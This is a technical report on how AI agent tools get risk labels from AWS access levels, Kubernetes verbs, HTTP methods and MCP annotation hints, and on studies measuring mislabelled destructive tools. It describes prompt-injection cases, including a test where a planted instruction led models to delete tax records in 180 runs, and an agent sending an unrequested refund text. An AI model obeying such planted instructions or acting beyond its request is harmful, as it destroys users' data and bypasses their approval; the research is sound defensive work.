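A builder might mark every read in IAM as high risk because reading a company's access rules is sensitive. SpecterOps describes how a similar precaution can fail, using a fictional company with a setup drawn from several real ones.

A company gives a large group of employees ReadOnlyAccess. A security review finds that they can list every user, group and policy in the account, so the cloud team adds a rule that denies all IAM actions. But the company also uses AWS Config, a service that records how everything in the account is set up, including the IAM policies. ReadOnlyAccess lets employees search that record with config:SelectResourceConfig, and the rule doesn't block this because the permission belongs to a different service.

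The labels would fail in the same way. Looking up a policy through IAM would get a high-risk label, while finding the same text through AWS Config would get a low-risk one. To prevent this, the labeller has to consider what information a call can return, because the service's name is a poor indicator of that.

AWS added the Config permission to ReadOnlyAccess in February 2020. A company that had carefully checked the policy in January would have had a working rule, then lost its protection without changing anything or receiving a warning. AWS still revises the policy often, from version 86 in 2022 to version 188 in July 2026, or about two versions a month. If a dataset records that an agent had "ReadOnlyAccess" but not the policy's version number, nobody can tell which calls the policy covered on the day of the session.

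### Reads that change something

Amazon SQS holds messages until a program is ready to process them. An online shop might put each new order in a queue. A worker program receives an order, processes it and deletes the message. Once a worker receives a message, SQS hides it from other workers so that two of them don't ship the same order. The message stays hidden for 30 seconds by default, though the shop can choose a longer time. If no worker has deleted it by then, it becomes visible again.

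Suppose the shop asks an agent to find out why orders are late, and the agent receives ten messages to see what they look like. This hides those ten orders from the workers and delays them further, though usually not for long. However, SQS also counts how often each message is received, and many companies configure it to move a message to a separate queue after a certain number of failed attempts. An agent that repeatedly receives the same order can use up those attempts, and the order then stays in the separate queue until someone notices.

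AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SQS* lists receiving a message under the access level Read. The ReadOnlyAccess policy also allows it, although Alestic doubted that a read-only role should allow taking messages off a queue.

The permission sqs:ChangeMessageVisibility, which lets an agent change how much longer a message stays hidden, has the level Write. An agent could use it to return the ten orders to the queue immediately. The call that repairs the mistake therefore gets a medium-risk label, even though the call that hides the orders gets a low-risk one. An agent with only ReadOnlyAccess can cause the delay but can't end it early.

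ReadOnlyAccess allows a few other changes. The entry config:Deliver* lets its holder tell AWS Config to save a snapshot of its records, which adds a file to the customer's storage. The permission logs:StopQuery lets its holder stop a running log search. Despite the "Get" in its name, cognito-identity:GetOpenIdTokenForDeveloperIdentity can register a new identity as well as retrieve an existing one, according to the description that Montoro quotes.

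Most of these effects are minor, and a builder could reasonably leave many of the labels at low risk. The effects matter more in a dataset meant to record whether each call changed anything, because some calls labeled "Read" do change something.

### Reads that cost money

A read can also be expensive. An agent can use logs:StartQuery to search a company's logs, and AWS generally charges for such searches by the amount of data they scan. An agent that searches 500 gigabytes of logs once a minute to see whether an error has gone away scans 720 terabytes in a day. Each search would have the same low-risk label as a search of a single small file.

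The permission dynamodb:Scan has a similar problem, because a scan reads every item in a table. On a large table, this costs far more than looking up one record. It can also slow down other programs if the customer has paid for a fixed amount of read capacity.

The AWS policy ReadOnlyAccess includes polly:SynthesizeSpeech, which turns text into spoken audio. The "read-only" label is defensible because the action doesn't have to change any stored data, but AWS charges by the length of the text. An agent that converted a company's entire document archive to speech would produce a large bill without changing the documents.

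Neither the permission nor its access level shows how much a call will cost. To estimate that, the labeller needs the call's arguments, the size of the data and, for an agent stuck in a loop, the number of earlier calls. A spending limit on the account is probably a better safeguard than a risk label, since it also covers repeated calls that each cost little.

### Writes with very different results

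Deleting and restoring a secret are not the only opposites that AWS puts under Write. The five permissions below have that level too.

| Permission | What its holder can do | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| s3:CreateBucket | Create an empty bucket | Yes, by deleting it |
| s3:DeleteBucket | Delete an empty bucket | Usually, by creating a new one and repeating the settings |
| sqs:ChangeMessageVisibility | Change how long a queue message stays hidden | Yes, by changing the time again or waiting |
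| sqs:DeleteMessage | Remove a message from a queue | No, unless another copy exists |
| iam:PassRole | Give a service a role to act with | Someone can withdraw the role, but not what the service has already done with it |

Even the names in the table are a poor guide to severity. S3 only deletes empty buckets, so deleting a bucket destroys no files, although it sounds far worse than deleting a message. The data is lost earlier, when the files are deleted through s3:DeleteObject. Deleting an empty bucket can still cause harm, because another customer may be able to take over its name and could then receive files from programs that still use it.

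A queue message may be the only record of a customer's order. Workers routinely delete thousands of messages a day, each after processing it. If an agent deletes one before anybody has processed the order, the customer gets nothing. Both kinds of deletion have the same permission, access level and form, so a labeller would have to look at the rest of the session to tell them apart.

The iam:PassRole permission can extend an agent's authority. Suppose an agent can't manage users, but it can create small cloud programs and pass them any role in the account. If one of those roles allows managing users, the agent could pass it to a program that manages users on the agent's behalf.

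Neither permission is especially dangerous alone. Creating programs with a harmless role is routine, and passing a role is of little use without a service to receive it. Labeling each permission separately therefore misses the risk, which depends on the combination and the role. Administrators can limit which roles a user may pass, so permission to pass roles might grant little in one account and nearly full control in another.

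The Permissions management level covers more direct grants of access. For example, sqs:AddPermission, which lets another account use a queue, is classified as both Permissions management and Write. Sharing a queue would therefore be labeled high-risk, while giving a new program an administrator's role would be labeled medium-risk.

Labelling the whole Write level as high risk would flag the role, but it would also wrongly flag calls such as creating an empty bucket.

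### Labels that different listings disagree about

Some labels look wrong because the builder has copied them from the wrong place. AWS runs servers that let AI agents use its services through MCP. *AWS AWS MCP Server IAM Actions*, a page on the unofficial reference site AWS Fundamentals, gives the level Read to aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool, a permission for one of these servers. If AWS had really classed a permission for read-write tools as Read, it would be the clearest case in the catalogue of a risky permission labelled as safe.

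There is no good evidence that it did. AWS's list of data-retrieval permissions for the server contains only two, CallReadOnlyTool and InvokeMcp. CallReadWriteTool isn't on the list, which is what we would expect if AWS classified it as Write.

The site also differs from AWS on two related servers, for Amazon's container services EKS and ECS. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon EKS MCP Server IAM Actions* lists the permission to call privileged tools as Read, but AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EKS MCP Server* lists it as Write. The site's *AWS Amazon ECS MCP Service IAM Actions* makes the opposite error, listing the permission to use read-only tools as Write, while AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon ECS MCP Service* lists it as Read.

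| Permission | Unofficial level | Official level |
|---|---|---|
| aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool | Read | Read |
| aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool | Read | Not among the data-retrieval permissions |
| aws-mcp:InvokeMcp | Write | List |
| eks-mcp:CallPrivilegedTool | Read | Write |
| eks-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool | Read | Read |
| eks-mcp:InvokeMcp | Write | Read |
| ecs-mcp:InvokeReadOnlyTools | Write | Read |
| ecs-mcp:UseMcp | Read | Read |

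The two sources disagree on four of the seven permissions with a known official level. The unofficial site may have made mistakes, or AWS may have corrected its labels after the site copied them. Either way, a builder who took labels from the unofficial pages would get false-safe labels and false alarms that AWS's current reference doesn't contain. This is an easy mistake to make because unofficial listings are easy to search and download.

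The correct level hardly matters any more for the first server because, according to AWS, the three aws-mcp permissions no longer have any effect. When an agent uses the server to delete a file from S3, S3 now checks whether the user behind the agent has permission to delete files. The AWS Security Blog presents this as a simplification, since customers no longer have to maintain separate permissions for MCP.

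It also removes a weak label, because "can call read-write tools" covered every change an agent might make through the server, whereas s3:DeleteObject at least identifies one kind of change. But companies that had denied CallReadWriteTool to keep their agents from changing anything lost that protection, and AWS tells them to rewrite their policies. A dataset that still used the old permission as a risk label would refer to a control that no longer exists.

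### A Kubernetes "get" permission that could run commands

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has its own permissions. Each combines a verb, such as "get" or "create", with the type of resource it applies to. Administrators commonly treat "get" as read-only and "create" as a write.

On each machine, a program called the kubelet manages the containers, the isolated packages in which the software runs. It provides measurements, logs and health checks to monitoring tools, but it can also run commands inside the containers. Until recently, a single broad permission, nodes/proxy, covered nearly all of this. Monitoring tools often had "get" on nodes/proxy because they needed to read measurements and some of the other information had no narrower permission.

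The kubelet chooses which verb to check based on the request's HTTP method. It requires "get" for a GET request and "create" for a POST request, which would normally stop a monitoring tool with only "get" from running commands. However, programs often run commands over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, and the WebSocket standard requires every such connection to begin with a GET request. The kubelet therefore checked only for "get", not "create". As Kubernetes (2026) acknowledges, security researchers showed early in the year that this supposedly read-only permission was enough to run commands in any container on the machines they could reach.

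Two labelling faults combined here. The kubelet based the verb on how the connection opened, when it should have based it on what the program did with the connection. And nodes/proxy grouped harmless measurements with one of the most powerful operations in the system. A correct verb would have stopped a monitoring tool with this broad permission from running commands, and narrower permissions would have greatly reduced what a wrong verb exposed.

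The maintainers replied that the kubelet was working as intended. They agreed that nodes/proxy was risky, but thought a second check for commands would be fragile and might miss cases. This concern has some merit, because every new operation would need its own exception. But Kubernetes had already added such a check to its central server, which now requires "create" permission to run commands, however the connection begins. So the maintainers were objecting to the effort and reliability of the fix, not defending "get" as a fair description.

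Instead, they added a warning to the Kubernetes documentation in January 2026 that "get" on nodes/proxy "is not a read-only permission". In April, they made a set of narrower permissions generally available in version 1.36, including nodes/metrics for measurements and nodes/pods for listing the running software. A monitoring tool with only these permissions can't run commands.

The old permission still works so that existing installations don't break. According to Kubernetes, dozens of widely used installation packages include it by default. An agent that manages such a system might therefore have either the narrow or the broad permission, and an administrator reading quickly could take both for read access.

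Comparing the HTTP method with the permission's verb would not have exposed the error. The method was GET and the verb was "get", so both suggested a harmless read, but Kubernetes had derived the verb from the method, so their agreement added no evidence. The same caution applies to Azure permissions that follow HTTP methods and to a few AWS permissions, such as es:ESHttpGet, which allows GET requests to a search database. A useful second check would need a source independent of the HTTP method, such as a description of the operation or a test of what it does.

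## How do agent tools take their labels from these conventions today?

Many agent tools already have labels taken from HTTP methods or cloud permission levels, usually because a program copied them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four hints that describe a tool's behaviour, and several programs fill them in from the HTTP method. AWS has built a read-only switch for agents based on its access levels. These labels can determine whether an agent acts without asking anyone.

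### The four MCP hints

MCP added tool annotations in March 2025. Besides a display title, they include four hints, each true or false, which Model Context Protocol defines as follows:

| Hint | If true | If false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify it | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive updates | The tool only adds things | true |
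| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | A repeat may have a further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | The tool works in a closed domain, such as the agent's own memory | true |

A client should ignore destructiveHint and idempotentHint when readOnlyHint is true, since a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything.

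MCP's readOnlyHint means that a tool changes nothing, while HTTP's "safe" means only that the client isn't asking for a change. A program that converts GET into "readOnlyHint: true" can therefore mislabel a tool that does change something.

MCP's definition of "destructive" is also narrow, because it excludes actions that only add something. Sending an email adds a message and paying an invoice adds a payment, so a careful builder could mark both tools as not destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych, however, use "destructive" for contacting other people and moving money. Merging their labels with MCP hints could therefore label the same kind of call both "destructive" and "not destructive". No MCP hint covers disclosure, cost or changes of authority.

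The hints default to their most cautious values, so a client that follows the specification assumes that a tool without hints may change things, destroy data, do further harm when repeated and reach the outside world. A program that fills in the hints can therefore only keep that level of caution or lower it. It removes false alarms, but any new mistakes it makes will label a tool as safer than it is.

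Not every client follows the defaults correctly. Apollo GraphQL's MCP server sets the hints by whether a GraphQL operation is a query or a mutation. It used to mark queries as read-only and leave out destructiveHint, which should have been enough. Its developers then noticed that OpenAI's software still seemed to apply the missing hint's default of "true", so they began explicitly marking queries as not destructive.

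### Trusting the hints

The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

Developers argued from the start about how clients should treat tool annotations. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, recounts that the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another developer, wanted clients to ignore hints from untrusted servers. The developers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

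The rule protects users from hints that are deliberately false, but not from hints that are wrong by mistake. A company may have good reason to trust its own server, but the hints can still be wrong because a program guessed them. Hungerford and colleagues add that most clients treat a server as trusted once someone has installed it.

### What the maintainers expect from hints

Clients most often use the hints to decide when to ask the user for approval. In the maintainers' examples, a client might skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one, and retry an idempotent one after a failure. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI also uses the hints in its approval decisions, according to a separate guide, *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026).

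Hungerford and colleagues also suggest using hints as one input to a policy, such as a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. In March 2026, no client let users filter tools by hint or showed hints in approval prompts. The closest widely used feature was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on.

According to the post, hints don't help a model resist malicious instructions hidden in a web page or calendar entry. They also don't enforce anything, so a builder who needs to guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox.

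A tool's risk also depends on the other tools in the session. Searching a mailbox is fairly harmless on its own. It becomes dangerous if the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send messages, because an attacker could then use a page to instruct the agent to find private emails and forward them. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Users often combine tools from several servers, so the developer of any one server can't label the combination.

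### What became of the proposals

Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026. One of them, number 1913 from GitHub and OpenAI, would mark the results of a call as sensitive or private and keep those marks on the data as it moved through a session, according to a discussion thread for a related Model Context Protocol proposal, *SEP-1862*. SEP-1862 would let a client request hints from the server about a particular call, based on its arguments, so a tool that can both read and delete files would no longer need the same label for both actions.

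The two drafts address weaknesses shared by HTTP methods and AWS levels, which give little information about disclosure and don't take a call's arguments into account. Neither draft has become part of the protocol, and Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* of April 2026 listed both as drafts. An interest group formed to study the subject, but it can only make recommendations. Under the protocol's rules, a proposal normally needs a working group as its sponsor, and it becomes dormant if it has no sponsor after 180 days.

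The July 2026 revision changed much of the protocol, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints. In late November, Model Context Protocol listed none of the five proposals as accepted or final, and the list of changes for the next revision didn't mention annotations. Builders therefore still have the four hints from March 2025.

### Why generators rely on the HTTP method

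Developers usually generate an MCP server rather than writing it by hand. They start from an OpenAPI document, which is a standard description of a web service's addresses, methods and arguments, and a program turns each operation into a tool.

Lane (2026), in *The MCP Layer Is Being Built Outside The Contract*, points out that this program has to fill in the hints, but OpenAPI has no field for whether an operation is destructive, so the program infers it from the method. Lane considers the method a fair guide to whether an operation reads or writes, but useless for the other hints. A deletion that the user can undo for thirty days isn't destructive in any way an agent should take into account, while a POST request that charges a credit card may be irreversible.

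Developers can add their own fields to OpenAPI documents, but few do so for agents. Lane searched 17,615 documents from 7,213 providers and found such fields at only ten. Those ten used thirteen different names for the fields, and one name had several incompatible meanings.

Some developers do this work out of public view. Speakeasy, whose software generates MCP servers, lets them write tool names, descriptions and access scopes in a separate file, which the software applies when it builds the server. Lane found 34 other kinds of Speakeasy field in the published documents, but none of these entries. Training data made from public OpenAPI documents would therefore include the HTTP methods but not the developers' later decisions about the tools.

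### Two generators that disagree about POST

The open-source generator rmcp-openapi has a complete mapping from methods to hints. Its developers set it out in rmcp-openapi's *Add support for standard MCP tool annotations*:

| HTTP method | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open world | Developers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | true | false | true | true | Safe and idempotent under the HTTP standard |
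| POST | false | false | false | true | Creates things and doesn't destroy existing data |
| PUT | false | true | true | true | Replaces things |
| PATCH | false | true | false | true | Modifies things |
| DELETE | false | true | true | true | Removes things, and a second deletion does nothing |
| Any other method | not set | not set | not set | not set | Unknown or unsupported |

The riskiest label rmcp-openapi assigns is the one for POST tools, which it marks as not destructive. If it left this hint out, a client would assume that a POST tool might be destructive, so the hint gives less warning than no hint would. The developers' reason applies when POST creates a record, but a POST request can also restore an old backup and overwrite a week of newer work.

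The new QUERY method is safe, but the mapping has no entry for it, so the last line would give a QUERY tool the cautious defaults. If a service moved its searches from POST to QUERY, as the IETF intended, their label would change from "not destructive" to "possibly destructive".

A similar generator, emcee, instead marks POST as destructive, along with PUT, PATCH and DELETE. Like rmcp-openapi, it marks GET as read-only and idempotent. Its developer, mattt (2025), added these hints in *Add tool annotations*, and emcee includes them in generated tools unless the user starts it with "--no-annotations".

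Both generators are based on the same HTTP standard, but it doesn't define "destructive", so each developer had to decide what POST usually does. A client that asks the user before every call that isn't read-only will treat both sets of tools the same way. A client that asks only before destructive calls will let an rmcp-openapi tool charge a credit card through POST without a warning, but will interrupt the user when an emcee tool uses POST for a search.

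Under the earlier threshold, c/(L + c), if a serious POST call does a hundred times as much harm as a needless question, emcee's choice is better when more than about 1% of POST calls are serious. For a service that uses POST mainly for searches, rmcp-openapi's choice may be better. Neither generator can distinguish these two kinds of service by HTTP method.

### Declaring effects instead

StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, asks for a declaration for each action. In StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), every action lists one or more effects: read, write, delete, search or execute. Software then derives the hints by three rules:

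- readOnlyHint is true if every effect is read or search.
- destructiveHint is true if any effect is delete.
- openWorldHint is always true, because the actions call outside services.

StackOne never infers idempotentHint. It calls the HTTP method "a poor proxy" for actions that involve several steps or choose between different requests. Such an action may have no single method to infer the hint from, and a series of idempotent requests can still do damage when repeated, as in Mogul's price list example. An author who knows an action is idempotent can set the hint by hand.

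The labels depend on the derivation rules as well as the declarations. An author would naturally declare replacing a customer's record as a "write", which StackOne's rules treat as not destructive. But MCP reserves "not destructive" for tools that only add things, so the generators' label for PUT is closer to MCP's definition here. "Execute" has the same problem, because a database command that drops a table isn't labeled destructive unless the author also declares "delete" or overrides the hint.

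The table below compares the three systems, assuming that StackOne's authors declare the most natural effect and override nothing.

| Action | rmcp-openapi | emcee | StackOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by POST | Not destructive | Destructive | Read-only |
| Charge a card by POST | Not destructive | Destructive | Not destructive |
| Replace a record by PUT | Destructive | Destructive | Not destructive |
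| Delete a record that stays recoverable for thirty days | Destructive | Destructive | Destructive |
| Send a message by GET | Read-only | Read-only | Not destructive |

Declaring effects helps in the first and last rows, where the HTTP method is misleading about whether the call changes anything. It doesn't help with the recoverable deletion, because "delete" covers both temporary and permanent removal. StackOne added effects to its whole existing catalogue but doesn't explain how it chose them, so their accuracy is hard to judge.

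### The AWS read-only switch

The AWS API MCP Server lets an agent run AWS commands from the user's computer, with the user's credentials. Its READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY setting, which is off by default, restricts the agent to reading. AWS says the setting allows only operations "where the Access level column is not Write".

Taken literally, the rule is the wrong test because it checks only for Write, and Permissions management and Tagging are separate levels. It would stop an agent from uploading a file but might let it give a user administrator permissions. For permissions with two levels, such as "Permissions management, Write", the result depends on how the software reads the entry.

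Elsewhere in the same document, AWS describes the switch differently. The server compares commands with a list of known read-only actions and runs only those on the list. AWS also states that read-only mode disables all operations that change anything.

| Permission | AWS access level | If only the exact entry "Write" is blocked | If only known reads are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| secretsmanager:GetSecretValue | Read | Allowed | Allowed |
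| iam:TagRole | Tagging, Write | Allowed | Blocked |
| iam:AttachRolePolicy | Permissions management, Write | Allowed | Blocked |
| secretsmanager:DeleteSecret | Write | Blocked | Blocked |

The list of known reads fits AWS's stated purpose much better, and the sentence about the column is probably loosely worded. An administrator can check by turning on the switch and asking the agent to tag a test resource. Even so, a labelling script that copies the sentence's wording and marks everything except "Write" as low risk could mislabel the permissions that change who controls the account.

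The strict version still lets through reads that return credentials, as AWS itself warns.

A read can also change files on the user's own computer. AWS explains that "read-only" refers to the class of the API operation, not to the file system. Downloading a file from S3 counts as a read, but the command can overwrite a local file without confirmation. The August 2025 documentation (AWS) listed no limit on where the command could overwrite files. The current version restricts files named directly in a command to one working folder by default, but doesn't restrict files that those files refer to.

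Another setting, REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT, makes the server ask for the user's consent before any operation that isn't read-only. It is also off by default and works only with clients that can pass these requests to the user. With both settings off, the main limit on what the agent can change in the account is the user's AWS permissions, which AWS calls the primary control.

AWS has since replaced this server with one it hosts itself. Its server for the business software SAP has a more cautious default, starting in read-only mode. AWS labels each of that server's tools Read or Write. It labels the tool that runs a company's custom functions Write, even though some of those functions may only look something up.

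### Limiting agents by policy

Administrators can also restrict agents without relying on a tool's label. When a request comes through an MCP server that AWS hosts, AWS adds two context keys, which are facts about the request that a policy can refer to. The key aws:ViaAWSMCPService records that the request came through such a server, and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP records which one.

One example policy from AWS lets a user read S3 files by any route but not delete files or buckets through an agent's server. The ban doesn't cover files the user deletes directly, though another policy would have to permit that. A second example blocks every request that arrives through these servers. The service that receives the request, such as S3, checks the policy each time, so a wrong hint in the tool's description doesn't affect what is allowed.

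The keys identify a request's route but not its risk, so the administrator still has to choose which permissions to deny. AWS's example follows the usual practice of blocking deletion but not reading, so an agent under that policy could copy every customer record stored in S3.

The keys also cover only the servers that AWS hosts. The older API server runs on the user's computer and sends ordinary AWS commands, so a policy based on these keys wouldn't identify its requests as coming from an agent. The same is true of requests from a script that an agent writes and runs itself.

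### From a GET address to a skipped confirmation

A developer's choice of HTTP method can affect a customer. Suppose a company has an old internal service that texts a customer whenever it receives a request such as `GET /notify?customer=4417&text=hello`. Telegram's bot API also accepts GET requests that send messages, so the design is plausible.

1. A developer describes the service in an OpenAPI document and lists the operation under GET. The format has no field for recording that it sends a text.
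2. The company uses rmcp-openapi to turn the document into an MCP server. The "notify" tool gets the hints read-only, not destructive, idempotent and open-world.
3. The company's client trusts these hints because the company runs the server itself.
4. A support worker asks the agent to suggest a reply to customer 4417, whose order is late. The agent writes a draft that offers a full refund and, misunderstanding the request, calls "notify" with it.
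5. The client sees a read-only tool and skips the confirmation dialog. The customer receives the offer.

A lost connection could make this worse. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the ability to resume a broken response, so a client that still needs the result has to send the call again as a new request. Because the "notify" tool is supposedly idempotent, the client may resend the call automatically, and the customer would get the text twice.

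No one in this chain lied, and the generator and the client both worked as their developers intended. The only warning was the open-world hint, which was correct. But rmcp-openapi puts that hint on every tool it generates, so a client that asked for confirmation whenever it saw the hint would also ask before looking up the weather.

Changing the address to accept only POST might not be enough to fix the problem. The generator would then mark the tool as neither read-only nor destructive, and a client that asks for approval only for destructive tools would still send the text. With emcee, the client would ask for approval before using the POST version but would still use the original GET version without asking. Turning off emcee's hints would also have protected the customer if the client followed MCP's defaults, but the support worker would then have to approve every search.

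## How well do declared tool labels match what the tools do?

The customer with the late order received an unapproved refund offer because the "notify" tool had a false read-only hint. To find out how common such errors are, someone has to compare the labels on real tools with what the tools do. Researchers did parts of this work in 2026 and found three different problems:

- **Missing labels.** The tool has no hints, so a client that follows MCP's defaults treats even a harmless search as possibly destructive.
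- **Uninformative labels.** The hint is correct but doesn't help with a decision, such as "not destructive" on a tool already marked read-only.
- **Wrong labels.** The hint marks a tool as safe although it deletes files, or as destructive although it only searches.

Almost all of these studies took the labels as published, whatever their origin. A hint looks the same whether a developer chose it carefully or a generator copied it from an HTTP method. The results therefore apply to tool labels in general, and inherited labels could match what the tools do better or worse than the results suggest.

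### Missing labels

For the largest count, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. It listed 18,688 distinct servers. They left out about half, which had no remote address, because they would have had to run those servers' code themselves. They requested tool lists from the other 9,234, and 4,838 servers returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

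74.0% of the tools had at least one of the four MCP hints, and 61.7% had all four. But a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher's tools, the shares fall to 52.8% and 30.3%.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from a subset of those that run on the user's own computer, and tried to start each one once. Only 195 worked, and 58.8% of their tools had no hints, compared with 41.5% for a hand-picked set of well-known servers. But popular servers can lack labels too. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 servers from GitHub projects ranked by stars and found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

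| Tools examined | Number | Without annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers, all publishers (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random local servers (Afsar) | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| GitHub projects ranked by stars (Shi, Fu and colleagues) | 1,856 | 82.5% |

Afsar also noticed that developers labelled either all of a server's tools or none. Of the 194 working servers that offered tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had no hints. Dropping unlabelled tools from a dataset will therefore remove whole servers, and perhaps whole kinds of work.

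### Labels that don't help

The destructiveHint label concerns harm most directly. Trofimov and Novikov found it on 65.8% of the tools in their census, but most of those were also marked read-only, which means a client should ignore the hint. The hint applied to only 12.9% of the tools, and 3.1% were actually marked as destructive. Excluding the largest publisher hardly changes these last two figures.

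The low figure could mean that few tools are destructive or that developers rarely label them as such. The census can't show which, because Trofimov and Novikov read the declarations without calling any tools. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues found some evidence of missing warnings. They had language models list every tool in 40 code repositories, and classed 319 of the 1,519 tools (21%) as destructive. Their definition is broader than MCP's and they sampled different servers, so the difference between 21% and 3.1% is only rough evidence.

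In the census, 39.9% of tools have the same combination of labels (read-only, not destructive, idempotent and open-world). rmcp-openapi gives this combination to every GET tool, but the census doesn't record whether a generator produced these labels. Most of these tools came from the largest publisher, and without that publisher the share falls to 7.3%.

#### Why one scale is not enough

Trofimov and Novikov argue that a builder can't turn the hints into a single score, from harmless to irreversible, because idempotence, invertibility and commutativity are separate properties. An operation is invertible if another operation can restore the earlier state, and two operations commute if they give the same result in either order.

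For example, adding to a counter and deleting a record can differ in how safely an agent can retry them, undo them, and run them alongside another agent. Which of the two is safer depends on which of these the agent is about to do.

Commutativity is also a property of a pair of operations, and it can depend on the current state. Two withdrawals of 60 euros commute if the account holds 200 euros. If it holds only 100, whichever comes first succeeds and the other fails. A label on the "withdraw" tool alone can't show whether two withdrawals commute.

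### Wrong labels on destructive tools

Finding wrong labels requires checking what the tools do. Yao and colleagues read the code of tools in 1,000 repositories from the MCP registry, made up of the 200 with the most stars and 800 drawn at random from the rest. They counted a tool as destructive if a call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

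They worked in four steps:

1. A program found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, using signs such as the word "delete" in a name or an existing destructive hint.
2. The researchers drew 366 of the flagged tools. Two language models from different companies read the code separately and decided whether each tool was destructive and what protection its server provided.
3. The two models agreed on destructiveness for 89% of the tools and on the type of protection for 95%. Corrected for chance agreement, the scores were 0.70 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. A third model settled the disagreements, which left 269 destructive tools.
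4. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the protection for 58, and on destructiveness for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about.

In all five disagreements about destructiveness, the models labeled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The models therefore probably overcount destructive tools somewhat.

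The flagging program had missed most destructive tools, so Yao and colleagues used the 40 fully listed repositories to correct their estimates.

| Protection provided by the server | Share of destructive tools | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation and no destructive hint | 70% | 43–88% |
| A destructive hint only | 20% | 6–44% |
| A confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% | 4.4–16% |
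| A question to the user, but the tool runs anyway if the client can't show it | 0.2% | not given |
| A refusal unless a person has answered | 0.5% | not given |

The 70% includes both missing labels, such as a deletion tool without hints, and wrong ones, such as a deletion tool marked "read-only". Its interval is wide because it depends heavily on the tools that the program missed. In the 40 repositories, the program found 188 of the 319 destructive tools and flagged only 54. Searching by warning signs therefore worked poorly, which is a reason to distrust risk tiers based on keywords, such as those Tatsat and Shater used.

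#### A rule that exposes false-safe labels

Yao and colleagues then paired the 269 destructive tools with 41 open-source clients (25 applications and 16 programming kits for building agents). For each pair, they worked out whether the default settings required a person to approve the call. No approval was required in 60.7% of the pairs with applications.

They also calculated what would happen if every client asked the user unless a tool was annotated as read-only or non-destructive. The results for the applications follow.

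| | Current defaults | Ask unless annotated safe |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which a destructive tool runs without approval | 60.7% | 5.4% |
| Pairs in which the user is asked about a harmless tool | 32.5% | 82.6% |

The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools wrongly labeled as safe. Under the new rule, a client skips asking the user for approval only if a hint marks the tool as safe. Every tool in the first row is destructive, so a call can go through without approval only if the tool has a false safe hint and its server doesn't ask the user either. The figure is also 5.4% for all 41 clients because their own defaults no longer matter.

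Needless questions increased mostly because labels were missing. Only about 17% of the harmless tools had a hint that would have spared the user a question. But the program had flagged all of these tools as possibly destructive, so the share may differ for ordinary searches.

The 5.4% is probably too low. The program looked for warning signs, so it could easily miss a tool falsely labelled as safe, such as a deletion tool with an innocent name and a "read-only" hint. When Yao and colleagues added the unflagged destructive tools, the share rose to at least 10.6% for all clients. The true figure could be higher, because they assumed that the tools the program never found had no hints.

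Some of these labels, such as "not destructive" on an email tool, are correct under MCP's narrower definition of "destructive" but still false-safe for a client that uses them to decide whether to ask the user for approval. Asking before using any tool not labeled read-only would catch such cases, but users would see more prompts.

#### How often is a safe label wrong?

The 10.6% is the share of destructive tools that are labelled safe. A builder who sees a safe label needs to know instead what share of the tools labelled safe are destructive. Neither study measured this, but combining their results gives a rough estimate.

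If 21% of tools are destructive and 10.6% of those have a safe label, then about 2.2% of all tools are destructive but labelled safe. In the census, excluding its largest publisher, about 35% to 50% of tools had a hint marking them as safe. Dividing 2.2% by those shares suggests that roughly 4 to 6% of safe labels, or about one in twenty, are on destructive tools. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two studies covered different servers and the 10.6% is a minimum. It also leaves out tools that disclose data without being destructive.

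#### Clients that ignore the label

A correct label helps only if the client uses it. In 39 of the 41 clients that Yao and colleagues examined, a destructive hint did not affect whether the client asked the user for approval.

The researchers tested the consequences with a note-keeping server whose deletion tool was correctly marked as destructive. A user asked an agent to list the notes and delete one called "old draft". The list also contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025". The researchers ran this test 400 times, with five inexpensive models and four programming kits. The models tried to delete the tax records in 180 runs and succeeded in all 180, because nothing in the default settings stopped the call.

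#### Comparing hints with a registry of reversible actions

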